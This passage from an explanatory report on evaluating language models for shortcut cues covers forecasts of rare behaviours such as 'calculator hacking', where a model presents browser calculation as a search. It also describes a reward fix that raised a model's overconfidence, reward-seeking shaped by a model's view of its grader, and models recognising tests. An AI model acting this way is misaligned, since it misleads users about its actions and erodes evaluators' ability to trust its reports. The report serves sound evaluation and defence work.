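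The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Their tests on coding agents suggest that simulating the tools more realistically can reduce this problem.

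Outside auditors can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones as a rough substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT data.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Removing a known shortcut from a reward model can cause other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long answers. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so using that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

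A small calculation shows how one bias can replace another. Suppose that length and confidence both have a standard deviation of 1 in the original model's answers, with a correlation of −0.5 because hedging takes extra words. The reward rises by *g_L* per unit of length and *g_C* per unit of confidence, and training penalises departures from the original model with strength β. If both features follow a bell curve, then

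rise in average confidence = (g_C − 0.5g_L) / β

When all three quantities are 1, confidence rises by 0.5. Removing the reward for length makes it rise by 1 instead, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a fix removed a bias, swapped it for another, or overcorrected, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The same scores can occur with any of these outcomes, depending on which model is later trained on the reward. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

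They also prove that the evaluator can tell these outcomes apart by measuring the trained model's own answers, as long as the measurements include true quality and the other biases. They recommend trying the corrected reward on at least two starting models of different origins and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. This protects only against biases on the evaluator's list.

Reducing one cue can also reduce others correlated with it. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the others usually declined too, so a developer who wants fewer emojis may also lose useful tables. Probes for one style responded to formatting in general, while autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the targeted style.

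### Unknown cues, shared blind spots and reinforcement learning

Every method that starts from a list of cues will miss some. The best remedy is to look for bad behaviour first and its cause afterwards. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1, and it found calculator hacking, which was new in that model, without anyone having listed it. But OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so developers also need tests that provoke rare failures.

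A screening model may share the blind spot it is supposed to find, just as model judges give higher scores to models whose errors resemble their own. In the replay study, GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. Any misbehaviour it couldn't recognise would be missing from both sets of grades, so the forecast would still look accurate.

A second screener helps less if it tends to miss the same shortcuts as the first. If two screeners each miss 20% of shortcuts independently, 4% get past both. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between leading models' errors as judges. If the screeners' misses were equally correlated, 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.16, or about 13%, would get past both. Ravuru and Srivastava reduce this risk by using models from different families, a program to check whether the cue is gone, and people to audit a sample. A developer could also plant known shortcuts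 in a copy of the data and count how many the screener finds, though planted cues may be easier to find than natural ones.

Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in the evidence. The forecasts made before training all concern fixed datasets, and the length-penalty experiment used a small model and only 600 training steps. A developer can still screen the reward model before the run, because it learns from fixed preference data. In the strength experiments, reward models relied more heavily on the same cues as classifiers did. The developer can then test snapshots during the run, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and replay conversations with the finished model. Reward-seeking depends on what the model has inferred about its grader, and editing a word or background will not reveal it, so it needs a separate test.

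### A shared test set of shortcut conflicts

Developers could combine these methods in a test set that they all use. The sizes below are suggestions:

1. **Choose about 50 cues.** Include cues with high strength ratings, cues from audits of preference data, and known failures of released models, such as favouring flattery or a confident tone. Add new ones whenever an open search finds them.
2. **Write 300 items for each cue.** Each item needs a version without the cue, a version where the cue suggests a particular wrong answer, and a version with an irrelevant edit of similar size. People should check that the right answer is the same in all three. Place the items inside realistic conversations, since GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Keep half of the items secret.
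3. **Check the items on two small models.** Train one on data where the cue always predicts the label, and the other on data with many counterexamples. If the first doesn't follow the cue, or the second does, rewrite the items.
4. **Test reference models.** Use models from several developers, and several seeds of at least one small model, and publish the results for each cue separately.
5. **Test the new model** after supervised fine-tuning, during reinforcement learning and before release. After fixing one shortcut, repeat the test for every cue.

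The score for each cue is the share of answers that switch to the suggested wrong answer when the cue appears, minus the share that switch to it after the irrelevant edit. If 45 of 300 answers switch with the cue and 9 switch with the irrelevant edit, the score is 15% − 3% = 12%. Developers should agree on a limit for each cue in advance, with lower limits for cues that could cause serious harm.

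| Reference models | New model | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Models learn the cue easily, or their data share it | Add counterexamples, and don't rely on another company's model to catch the error |
| Pass | Fail | Something in this model's own training | Search its post-training data for the cue |
| Fail | Pass | Better training data, or test items that leaked into training | Compare scores on the public and secret items |
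| Pass | Pass | Little reliance on this cue | Look for other cues in replayed conversations |

Failing the test shows that the model relies on the cue, because the cue is what changed. It doesn't show how often users will trigger the failure, which developers can estimate by replaying real conversations. If none of the 300 answers switches, the true rate for prompts like these is probably below 1%. A pass therefore lets a developer stop worrying about one cue in one kind of prompt, but a cue that nobody has listed could still cause the model to fail.
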